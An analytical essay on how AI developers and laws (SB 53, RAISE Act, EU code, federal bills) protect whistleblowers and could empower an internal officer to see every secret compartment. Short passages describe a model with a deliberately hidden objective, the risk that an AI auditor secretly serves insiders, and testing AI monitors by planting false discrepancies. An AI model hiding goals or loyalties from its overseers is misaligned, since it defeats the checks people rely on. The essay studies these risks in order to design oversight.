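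When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, the team can leave the decision with them. Otherwise, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee "as appropriate". OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

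Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is the first example on OpenAI's list of safety concerns. Suppose the March breach happened at OpenAI and one of the testers reported it. The compliance team would ask who let the programmers use the model and whether those people knew that the test was unfinished. These are sensible questions about a disputed judgement, but the tester is claiming that the company broke a promise, which it could have done even if the right people made the decision and were well informed.

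The tester might try the misconduct procedure instead. OpenAI treats a violation of AI safety law as misconduct, but a violation of its own safety policies counts only if it was intentional. The tester is unlikely to know what the tools team intended. Under California law, whether the breach was illegal depends on which document contained the promise.

OpenAI protects reports to outsiders more broadly than Anthropic, whose policy covers them only if they concern violations of law. OpenAI's staff may take any concern to Congress, a regulator or the California attorney general without telling the company first, and the policy protects those who do so in good faith. This permission does not cover reports to journalists, and OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct.

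An employee may not be able to enforce any of these promises. AIWI points out that internal policies generally create no legal rights unless they are explicitly written to do so. American technology companies also usually keep the right to dismiss people at will. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. A law protecting only reports to the government would therefore not protect most of these people. The figure does not prove that internal reporting is riskier, since most whistleblowers may start by reporting inside the company.

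### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other developers have given the work to existing corporate bodies. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft relied on its internal auditors and board for oversight, and allowed employees to raise concerns about the framework anonymously. Google DeepMind, in its framework of the same month, sent plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal councils for approval. Only an auditor resembles a designated witness, because an auditor checks whether people followed a plan, while a council approves the plan beforehand.

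xAI has a whistleblowing policy but had not published it as of late 2025. In July of that year it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that the policy applied only to xAI employees. It again described the policy as non-public in the Future of Life Institute's November survey. The explanation is weak, because outsiders who rely on a company's safety promises have an interest in whether its employees can report a broken one. When AIWI began campaigning for publication in July 2025, it named OpenAI as the only exception to the industry's secrecy, though Anthropic has since become another.

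A private policy can still be good, and the law now sets a minimum standard for it. Google, Meta and Microsoft all earn far more than California's revenue threshold, so the full set of duties applies to each of them once it starts training a model above the computing power threshold.

### California's duty to keep a promise

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

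Every large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because the developer must comply with its framework, the commitments in it are legally binding. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the internal governance that ensures people carry it out. It must also cover how the developer reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house.

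Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. It is trivial for the biggest developers, so the prospect of a public lawsuit probably deters them more than the money.

If a company's framework makes only vague promises, the duty requires little of it. Lawmakers increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, including some for risk governance.

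Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document they designate under the law. Under California law, OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applies the governance framework's processes to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. A promise to test for biological knowledge before employees use a model would seem to fall outside that framework. If OpenAI had made the March promise only in the Preparedness Framework, it could break the promise without clearly breaking the law. Anthropic similarly separates its Responsible Scaling Policy from its legal compliance documents.

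A court might reject this distinction. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and both companies' voluntary documents fit that description fairly well. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them.

The law makes an exception for statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the March example, an executive who announced that the company had tested every model before use could have been sincere, because the work was split into compartments and nobody had seen both dates. It is less clear whether it was reasonable to announce this without having someone compare the dates. The exception therefore gives a developer a legal reason to appoint a designated witness, although the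 law does not require one.

### Which employees California protects

California's new whistleblower rules apply to a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through one of several routes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

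The testers in the March example are very likely covered, because they assess whether a model could help someone make such a weapon. The programmers who received the untested model probably aren't. An engineer who protects model weights from theft is probably covered, since a theft that causes harm can be a critical safety incident. A vendor's contractors are generally not the developer's employees. These rules would therefore not have protected most of the 50,000 people on Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms if they had noticed the problem.

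A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not retaliate, or use a contract to prevent the report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the transparency law or that its activities, even if they break no rule, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

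The second ground addresses a public complaint by AI employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The signers objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

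California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report suspected violations of law, and the legislature expressly preserved their right to report violations of the new statute. A programmer who learns that the company has broken its legally required framework can therefore report it. But a programmer who believes a model is dangerous, and can't point to a broken rule, does not get the new protection. Limiting that protection to safety staff therefore excludes more witnesses when a company has promised less in its framework, because fewer dangers then involve a broken rule.

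Compartments further reduce legal protection, because a covered employee who holds only half of the evidence may have a suspicion but no reasonable cause. The law sets an easier standard for using the company's anonymous channel, which covered employees can do if they believe in good faith that their information indicates a danger or violation. But the ban on retaliation still requires reasonable cause, so someone who reports a hunch must rely mainly on staying anonymous.

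The law protects designated witnesses from retaliation if their job includes managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's reporting policy promises no protection to the RSO, but the law almost certainly covers the RSO as an employee. If Anthropic punished the RSO for telling a superior or the attorney general about a breach, the RSO could sue. The RSO would have to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, and Anthropic would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The court could order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees if the RSO won, but these protections are useful only if the RSO learns of the breach.

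### What the reporter and the directors must hear

Large frontier developers must provide the anonymous channel and send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. If the tester files a report on March 12, the first update is due by about April 12. In its policy, OpenAI promises someone who raises a safety concern anonymously only that the compliance team will follow up and report when its review is over. OpenAI may well send monthly updates where the law requires them, but an employee would not learn of that right from this part of the policy.

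The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a compliance team cannot withhold a covered employee's report from the board just because it considers the matter minor. This requirement is stricter than OpenAI's "as appropriate" wording and close to what Anthropic already promises.

If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the developer does not have to share it with that person. The exception depends on what the reporter alleges, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's safeguard against self-investigation.

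Beginning on January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the covered-employee reports that the office has reviewed. This should tell outsiders a little about how often employees use their new rights, but it won't include complaints that stayed inside a company. A low number could mean that developers keep their promises, that employees trust the internal channels or that they are afraid to use any channel, and readers won't be able to tell which from the total alone.

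California also receives some information that the public does not. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. They may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. These records may let investigators find out later what a company knew.

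### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. They also define a large frontier developer by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

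New York's amended RAISE Act requires developers to publish frameworks that cover their internal governance and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the amended act contains no whistleblower protections. The bill as introduced included them, along with a requirement for outside audits. Lawmakers removed the protections during an earlier round of amendments, and the final version also omits the audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Workers in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower statute.

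Regulators may yet add to the act's requirements. The act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department's cybersecurity regulation already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a qualified head of security who reports to the board. It would be the natural agency to try something similar with AI developers, if its new authority reaches that far.

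### The European code

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice describes who should check whom in more detail than either state law does. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

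Commitment 8 divides responsibility for the most serious risks in much the same way as the three lines of defence. The senior executive who monitors these risks must not also run activities such as research or product development. Anthropic's 2024 arrangement, in which the chief science officer was also the RSO, would fit poorly with this rule.

Signatories should also give the people in each line appropriate resources, including access to information. Of these rules, this one comes closest to addressing compartments, but the company has considerable room to decide what is appropriate. An internal auditor could use it to argue for access to the testing records, but would not automatically get access if the team refused.

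Signatories to the code commit not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks, and to remind staff each year of the company's whistleblower policy. EU whistleblower law applies whether or not a company has signed, and it covers many more people than California's new rules, so a contractor in Dublin could have better protection than a programmer in San Francisco who saw the same thing. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and board members among those who may be protected. Even going to the press can qualify for protection, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

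### Bills in Congress

No federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. A companion bill is before the House. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the proposals.

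The bill would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. A worker who lost a job for reporting could get it back, with double the lost pay. Unlike California's rules, the bill does not limit protection to safety staff, so both the programmers and the testers in the March example could qualify.

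AIWI wants Congress to add a ban on obstructing reports, including through confidentiality agreements. It also wants courts to be able to intervene early when there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, and it wants the law to protect people who go public after other routes have failed or when the danger is imminent and serious. Early intervention would matter a good deal to a designated witness, because double back pay at the end of a long case does not restore access to the records in the meantime.

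Binding federal rules looked unlikely in the autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. At the end of that month, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump on the safety of frontier models.

### No law opens every compartment

None of these laws requires a developer to appoint an officer who can see every compartment, and neither does the European code or the federal bill. California requires a company to describe its governance and pass reports to its directors, but lets the company decide who looks for breaches and what they may access. The European code asks for more independent checking but does not guarantee the checker unlimited access. The table compares these rules with the published arrangements at Anthropic and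 OpenAI.

| Developer or law | Named role | Anonymous channel | Reporting to the board | Right to see every compartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Quarterly, on formal reports of noncompliance | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group for safeguards, compliance team for reports | Yes | Safety concerns "as appropriate" | None in the Frontier Governance Framework |
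| California's SB 53 | None required | Required at large developers, for covered employees | At least quarterly, on reports made through the channel | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Left to the developer's framework, subject to future rules | No whistleblower provisions | Left to the developer's framework, subject to future rules | None |
| EU code of practice | Separate responsibilities for monitoring and assurance, with the choice of people left to the company | Depends on national law | Oversight by the board or a similar body | None, only "appropriate" access to information |
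| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | None required | None required | None required | None |

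## Giving a few people access to every compartment

With no law to follow, a company that wanted to give a designated witness access to every compartment would have to decide what that access includes. The witness couldn't read everything, because a large company produces more in a day than one person could read in a year. In practice, full access means that no team may refuse the witness's requests, and that the witness knows enough about what exists to make them. The US government has tried to give a few officials this kind of access to its secret programmes, with mixed results.

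### What the witness would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists in detail the records that outside auditors would need to check a developer. An employee doing similar work would need much the same records. The table below draws on the paper's list but begins with a register of every project and compartment, because a witness who has it knows what else to ask for.

| Record | Breach it could reveal | What it would miss |
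|---|---|---|
| Register of projects and compartments | A project that skipped a review the safety framework requires | Any project that nobody registered |
| Compute records | A training run that the company did not disclose, or that was larger than it reported | The purpose of the run |
| Training and evaluation logs | A test that finished late, used weak methods or gave a worse result than the company reported | Tests that nobody ran |
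| Records of internal model use | Staff using a model before testing finished, or without the promised filters | Use on systems that keep no logs |
| Decision documents | An approval without the required evidence, or by the wrong person | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Internal messages | Managers who knew of a problem and told the board there was none | Conversations in person |
| Interviews with anyone | A written procedure that staff routinely ignore | Facts that the person doesn't know or is afraid to mention |

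Many breaches appear only when someone compares two of these records. In the March example, one date is in the records of internal use and the other is in the evaluation log. Or suppose a team tests a model three times for dangerous biological knowledge. The model fails the first two tests and passes the third, and the decision document cites only the third. A witness who reads only that document sees a pass, but the evaluation log shows all three tests. Messages or interviews might show whether somebody hid the failures or had a good reason to discard them, such as a software fault.

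Training records matter because some problems are very hard to find by questioning the finished model. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

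*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to a company's records in stages. At the lowest of its four assurance levels, auditors get an organisation chart, a list of key staff and the company's written statements, and take much of this on trust. At the second level they also get compute allocation records, samples of the logs, decision records and interviews across several departments. At the third level they may examine any system, process or decision, and continuously read internal communications about safety and security. In January 2026 the paper judged that this third level was not yet feasible. Some of the obstacles, such as protecting secrets from outsiders, are smaller when the reader is an employee, but others, such as accounting reliably for computing power, are not.

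### Compartments the witness has not heard of

The right to open every compartment is useless when the witness doesn't suspect that a compartment exists. If a chief executive asks twelve engineers to make a version of the company's best model without safeguards, and keeps the project off the register, the witness has the right to inspect it but won't know to do so. This is worse than an ordinary refusal, because the witness at least learns from a refusal that there is something to see.

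Even a secret project uses chips, and people who know nothing about the project keep count of them. The witness can get the total from those people and subtract the chip time that registered projects, repairs and idle time account for. For example, a developer's 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If registered projects account for 205 million and repairs and idle time for 7 million, 4 million are unexplained, or just under 2%.

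If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a gap of 4 million chip-hours comes to roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. This is about 6% of the computing that brings a developer under California's transparency law, and could conceal a substantial training run. But the engineers in the example only need to remove the safeguards from an existing model, which might take a hundred chips for a day, or 2,400 chip-hours. That is one part in 90,000 of the total, too little for an accountant to notice.

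Reconciliation also fails if the engineers charge their work to a registered project, because the totals then match. The witness has to examine a random sample of jobs and ask what each one was for. Chips that the company rents through another firm may be missing from both sides of the calculation, and then only the invoices would reveal them. *Frontier AI Auditing* relies on this kind of compute accounting to expose undisclosed training runs, but calls it technically challenging and expects auditors at the lower levels to take the company's figures largely on trust. At the highest level, it would add surprise inspections and rewards for employees who report unaccounted-for computing power.

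Payroll records provide a second check. If a company pays 3,000 people, and its registered projects and support departments account for 2,980 of them, the witness can ask what the other 20 do. This would expose a secret team that works full-time, but not twelve engineers who keep their official jobs and spend Fridays on the secret project, or contractors whom a vendor pays. A project small enough to escape notice in either payroll or compute records may still show up in the other, but a small project with careful managers could escape both.

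A stricter remedy is to require projects to register before they get resources. The software that assigns chips could reject any job without a registered project number, and the finance department could refuse to pay salaries or invoices without one. The witness would automatically receive each new entry in the register. Hiding a project would then require someone to lie on a form or tamper with the software, and either act could leave evidence. Running an unregistered project would also be a breach in itself, so the witness wouldn't have to prove that the project was dangerous.

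### Secret programmes at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense faces the same problem with its special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than an ordinary top-secret clearance. Central offices in the Pentagon and the military services administer these programmes, and Congress oversees them under a statute similar to the registration rule above.

A section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars the Pentagon from starting a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees of Congress and waited 30 days. The section also provides for two annual reports. One gives the total budget request for all such programmes and, for each one, a description, milestones, and past and expected costs. The other justifies each new programme and identifies existing ones that resemble it. Legislators can check the total against the individual costs, although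 the Pentagon supplies both. Congress had scheduled the two reports, but not the 30-day rule, to end on December 31, 2021.

The Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement to include information in the reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. For these "waived" programmes, the secretary gives the information and the reason for the waiver only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The statute lists six committees and subcommittees, so at most twelve legislators receive it. This is much better than telling nobody, but if the twelve are busy or credulous, no other member of Congress can notice what they miss.

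The U.S. Code has similar rules for programmes under "alternative compensatory control measures", a separate category of secrecy. An AI developer's register would also need to cover restricted projects that go by other names. If it listed only "compartments", a manager could keep a project off it by calling the project a "restricted working group".

A handful of senior Pentagon officials could know about all the department's activities. Insiders called them "Super Users", as Priest and Arkin (2010) reported in *The Washington Post* after a two-year investigation. One of them said, "I'm not going to live long enough to be briefed on everything." Another described his first briefing, in a tiny, dark room where he wasn't allowed to take notes. Programme after programme flashed up on a screen until he shouted for it to stop, because he wasn't remembering any of it.

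These officials had nearly the access a designated witness would want, but it helped them little. The Pentagon's list of code names for special access programmes ran to 300 pages, and the intelligence agencies had hundreds more programmes with thousands of sub-programmes. James Clapper, then the Pentagon's top intelligence official, said that only God could see all of them. An AI company is far smaller, so a witness there has a better chance of keeping up, especially with staff and software to search the records. The Super Users' experience shows that briefings are a poor substitute for such searches, because the official in the dark room could see only what the briefers put on the screen, in the order they chose.

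Priest and Arkin also found people using secrecy against their own colleagues. One officer had to sign a document forbidding him to tell his four-star commander, with whom he worked every day, about a programme. Former intelligence officers said the CIA had reclassified some of its most sensitive information at a higher level so that staff at the new National Counterterrorism Center couldn't see it. A designated witness whose access stops at a particular clearance level could be shut out in the same way. To prevent this, the company would have to grant access to all levels, including any it creates later.

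Another defence official found a programme in his own budget and asked a colleague what it was, but the colleague refused to tell him. The budget showed him that the programme existed, as reconciliation is supposed to do, yet he still couldn't find out what it did. A witness therefore needs the right to enter compartments as well as access to the accounts.

Even with both, somebody has to be responsible for using them. In December 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, after several American agencies had received partial clues about him. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told legislators that "everyone had the dots to connect", but that he hadn't made clear who had primary responsibility. In the March example, by contrast, neither team had both pieces of information. Sharing the records with everyone would fix that, but each team might still assume that the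 other would compare the dates.

### The inspector general who was refused "all records"

Federal inspectors general resemble designated witnesses more closely than the Super Users do, because their job is to look for wrongdoing and waste. They audit and investigate their own agencies, and report to both Congress and the agency's head. A 1978 law gives each inspector general access to "all records" relating to the programmes they oversee. The Justice Department and its inspector general disagreed for more than five years about which records this covered.

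The department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz (2015), testified to the Senate in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* that the department had never questioned this right before 2010. FBI lawyers then objected to giving his office evidence from grand juries, wiretaps and credit records, and named about ten other categories that the office might not be entitled to see. Horowitz told Federal News Network that no law or policy had changed, "just the legal position of the FBI".

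Horowitz's office eventually got the records it needed in each disputed review, though sometimes months late. He usually had to take the matter to the head of the unit concerned, the attorney general or the deputy attorney general. The delayed reviews included two investigations into whether the FBI had retaliated against whistleblowers. For the three disputed kinds of evidence, the attorney general or the deputy could grant permission only after deciding that the review would help them manage the department. An inspector general who suspected the department's leaders of misconduct would therefore have had to convince them that investigating it was useful.

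Congress tried to settle the dispute in December 2014 by barring the Justice Department from spending money to deny its inspector general, Michael Horowitz, timely access to records. The FBI did not change its position, and Horowitz's office reported four failures to provide records on time.

On July 20, 2015, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that largely sided with the FBI (Department of Justice, 2015). The lawyers found that officials could share the protected evidence for most of the inspector general's reviews, but not for those with little or no connection to law enforcement or counterintelligence. They gave "routine financial audits" as an example of a weak connection, The Intercept (2015) reported. They reasoned that a general right to see records does not override a specific, carefully drafted secrecy rule unless Congress clearly says so.

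This position had some merit, since an official who wrongly disclosed wiretap evidence could face discipline, a lawsuit or even prosecution. The lawyers also said they were interpreting the law, not deciding what access would be good policy. Horowitz objected that the opinion let the department's own employees decide what their overseer could see. He added that preliminary research had found over 1,000 laws restricting disclosure, any of which another agency might now cite. The Commerce Department's inspector general had already abandoned an audit after the department's lawyers withheld records.

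An AI developer could easily have the same dispute. Suppose one company policy gives the witness access to "all records", while the biosecurity policy limits test results to six named scientists. A cautious security manager would follow the more specific policy and could, in good faith, refuse the witness the test results. The access policy needs to state that it overrides the others.

In December 2016 the U.S. Congress passed the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*, which gave inspectors general roughly this kind of access. They now have timely access to all relevant records despite any other law, unless Congress has passed one that expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. The act also exempted them from the federal rules on "matching programs" when they compare computerised sets of records, so they can look for discrepancies between two databases without going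 through the usual privacy procedures.

Congress made exceptions for some of the most sensitive secrets. The heads of several departments, including Defense, Justice and Energy, may deny their inspectors general certain information on grounds such as national security. If the Secretary of Defense blocks access, the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires the inspector general to inform several congressional committees within 30 days and the secretary to send them the reasons within another 30. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by letting a security chief refuse the witness access in an emergency, provided that the refusal and the reasons went straight to the board. The directors would then know that the witness had been denied access, though they might not learn what was in the compartment.

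### What full access does to security

A person with access to every compartment can leak secrets from all of them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, did enormous damage because his counterintelligence job gave him access to the identities of the agency's Soviet sources. A foreign intelligence service that wanted an AI developer's secrets would do better to recruit or hack the developer's designated witness than almost anyone else.

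If a company has 20 compartments and five people can open all of them, those five create roughly as much exposure as 100 employees who can open one compartment each, assuming everyone is equally trustworthy. The real exposure is greater, because a thief who has both a training method and the code that implements it can do more than two thieves with one each. But a company can vet and watch five people much more thoroughly than 100. Horowitz testified that his office had received some of the Justice Department's most sensitive information over 26 years, including material on the Ames case, and had always handled it properly. He was describing his own office's record, but his testimony is some evidence that wide access need not lead to leaks.

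The company can also limit what the witness could steal. Most of the records in the table are names, dates and totals, and none requires the witness to hold a copy of a model's weights. A sensible arrangement would therefore let the witness always see an index of every compartment, listing each record's date, author and subject, and open a record when there was a reason to. The index would not be enough if it was wrong or the problem was technical, so the witness would have to be able to use the right to open records in practice.

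The easiest further protection is to give the witness a read-only account, which cannot change or delete anything. This prevents sabotage and protects the witness from accusations of planting evidence. But the witness can't repeat a test with such an account. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects auditors at its second level to reproduce some of the company's evaluations, since a log can accurately record a badly run test. The witness would need a separate copy of the test environment or have to ask the testers to check their own work.

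Records are harder to steal if people can view them only on site, on the company's own machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this to the "clean rooms" that companies use during mergers, where a few people examine a rival's confidential information in isolation. But working this way takes longer and relies more on memory, as the Super User without a notepad found. A ban on notes would especially hinder a witness who has to compare dates in different compartments, so the witness should be able to keep notes in a secure place that the company's managers can't enter.

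Two-person approval means the witness can't open a compartment unless someone else agrees, so a spy would have to corrupt two people. But the second person can also refuse, delay or warn the team. If that person works for the managers under investigation, the company has recreated the Justice Department's permission rule. A second witness or a director would be safer. The company could also require approval only for the most dangerous contents and set a deadline for a decision. Under the 2016 act, when most other inspectors general ask for grand jury evidence, the attorney general has 15 days to decide, and a refusal must be reported to Congress with reasons.

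Logging everything the witness opens would help investigators trace a leak and might deter one, but anyone who read the log would see what the witness was investigating. If the witness opened the biology test records the morning after an anonymous report, the head of testing could guess what the report was about and perhaps who sent it. The log should therefore go to someone outside the chain of command that the witness is checking, such as a board committee. The security team could receive automatic alerts about unusual downloads without seeing the rest of the log.

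A ban on copying is the hardest restriction for a witness to accept. Without copies, the witness has no proof if somebody later alters or deletes a record, and has to ask the board to trust their memory. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training, to show later whether anyone has tampered with them. A fingerprint is a short string that software calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The same method would work for documents. The witness could take a document's fingerprint out of the compartment without revealing the contents, and later show whether the company had produced the same file. This doesn't help if the company deletes the file, so the witness also needs the power to order a team to preserve it.

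### Proposals for staff or AI systems that read across compartments

The closest published proposals to an employee with access to everything are plans for internal audit, including those by Schuett and by Gomez and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* would give outsiders comparable access at its upper levels. Forethought focuses on the danger that a few people could use powerful AI to take over a country, and its recommendations are less compatible with giving a single officer access to everything.

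Forethought thinks the biggest threat to a developer's safeguards comes from insiders, especially senior executives who have special permissions or can demand them. It therefore wants security measures that constrain even the most senior staff. A developer could require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards, or allow access only through a system that logs it. The company should also log and review how its staff use AI in general, with information about each person's role. These measures would produce many of the records a designated witness needs. Forethought acknowledges that companies have a reason to resist logging, because a court could order them to hand over the logs as evidence.

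Forethought wants information about a developer's AI capabilities, and about who uses them and for what, to go to several groups at once when publishing it would be unsafe. These groups include a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and independent auditors with enough access to check that the information is accurate and the redactions are appropriate. If the people at the top are the main danger, it makes little sense to rely on one officer they appoint. A designated witness would be one of several people with overlapping access, and hiding a project would require deceiving or corrupting all of them.

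An AI system could do some of the reading. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly. Forethought similarly mentions that outside auditors could put questions to AI systems that cannot leak confidential information. Anthropic's plan to have AI search a central log of its development work, described earlier, applies the same idea inside a company.

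In the March example, an AI reader that compared the two dates would report a seven-day mismatch and withhold everything about the biology test. It could repeat the comparison every night for every model, which no Super User could do. But someone who could ask it unlimited questions might reconstruct a secret from many small answers, so the company would have to restrict the questions or have a person check the replies.

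Like a human witness, an AI reader can't search a compartment that nobody has connected it to. Forethought warns that someone inside a developer could train a model to serve them secretly, and that AI systems conducting an audit might have such loyalties. This makes it hard to trust a developer's own model to read the developer's records and report on the people who trained it. Using another company's model would reduce this risk but would bring a rival's product into every compartment. A more practical check is to plant false discrepancies in the logs and see whether the AI reports them. The witness would choose what to plant, and would open the original records whenever the AI reported a real discrepancy.

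## How regulated industries empower and protect compliance officers

A designated witness with access to every compartment still depends on an employer who may dislike what the witness finds. Regulators of investment funds, banks and drug makers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they also rely on people inside companies to find what outsiders can't see. Their rules cover who may hire and fire these people, who may put pressure on them, what they may look at and when they must go to the authorities. The protections differ by industry, though, and few officers have all of them.

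### Appointment, pay and removal

In 2003 American investigators discovered that some fund companies were letting favoured clients profit at the expense of ordinary investors. A mutual fund typically sets its price once a day, when the stock market closes, and an order that arrives later should get the next day's price. Some firms gave late orders that day's price, so clients could trade on news released after the close. Others let clients trade rapidly in and out of a fund, a practice called market timing, despite telling the public that they discouraged it.

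Compliance staff had noticed some of this, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American funds, found that executives had overruled them for business reasons. The SEC reported this in *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers* (2003), which introduced its new rules. Some of the staff may have had no access to the fund's directors, and others may have felt unable to approach the directors once their own bosses had decided.

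The SEC's Rule 38a-1 requires every fund to have a chief compliance officer (CCO). The fund's board must approve the CCO's appointment and pay, and only the board can remove the CCO from the role. Each decision needs a majority of the independent directors. The adviser, the firm that manages the fund's investments, therefore can't replace a CCO on its own for telling the directors something embarrassing.

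The CCO can still be the adviser's employee. The SEC considered making the fund the sole employer, but funds typically have no staff. A CCO employed by the fund would have depended on information filtered through the adviser's senior managers rather than coming directly from the trading desk, and those managers would have been unlikely to consult an outsider before making a decision. The SEC therefore let the adviser employ the CCO but changed who controlled the job. An AI developer could make the same change with a board resolution.

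How much this would achieve depends on the board, because the rule protects the CCO from managers but not from the directors, who can dismiss the CCO at will. The SEC also expected career incentives to help, because a CCO who hid a serious failure from one board would struggle to get another's approval. That is plausible in an industry with thousands of funds, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so an officer who fell out with one by being too strict would have few others to apply to.

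### Pressure and access to the directors

Rule 38a-1 also bars the officers, directors and employees of the fund and its adviser from acting to "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" the CCO. The ban on misleading the officer would be especially useful in a company with compartments. In the March example, a manager who knew that programmers were already using the new model, but told the officer that nobody was, would break such a rule however "use" was interpreted. The rule wouldn't help if the manager didn't know they were using it.

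At least once a year, the CCO must give the board a written report on how the fund's policies worked, any changes to them, and every "material compliance matter" since the last report. The definition in FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices of certain investment companies* covers breaches of the law, breaches of the fund's own policies, and weaknesses in how the fund designed or carried out a policy. The CCO therefore has to tell the directors when a policy is too weak to work, even if everyone has followed it.

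At least once a year, the CCO must also meet the independent directors without management present. Because the meeting is compulsory, the officer can speak to the directors alone without alerting everyone that something is wrong, as a request for a private meeting would.

A year is a long time at an AI company, so the rule for swap execution facilities, which are trading platforms for certain derivatives, is closer to the right pace. Under the 2019 text reproduced by LegalFix, the CCO meets the board at least annually and its regulatory oversight committee at least quarterly, and removing the CCO requires a majority of the board. This rule is stricter than the SEC's on meetings but looser on reporting lines, because the facility may choose whether the CCO reports to the board or to its senior officer.

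Some fund companies asked the SEC to let them keep several compliance managers at different firms instead of making one person responsible for the whole fund. The SEC refused, arguing that this would "balkanize responsibility" and isolate the directors from the people who knew about problems. Its reasoning applies fairly directly to a developer whose security compliance, biosecurity and legal teams each check their own area.

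### Protection from dismissal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. The same rule applies to companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer checks whether the organisation follows data protection law and its own privacy policies. Under Article 38, the organisation may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

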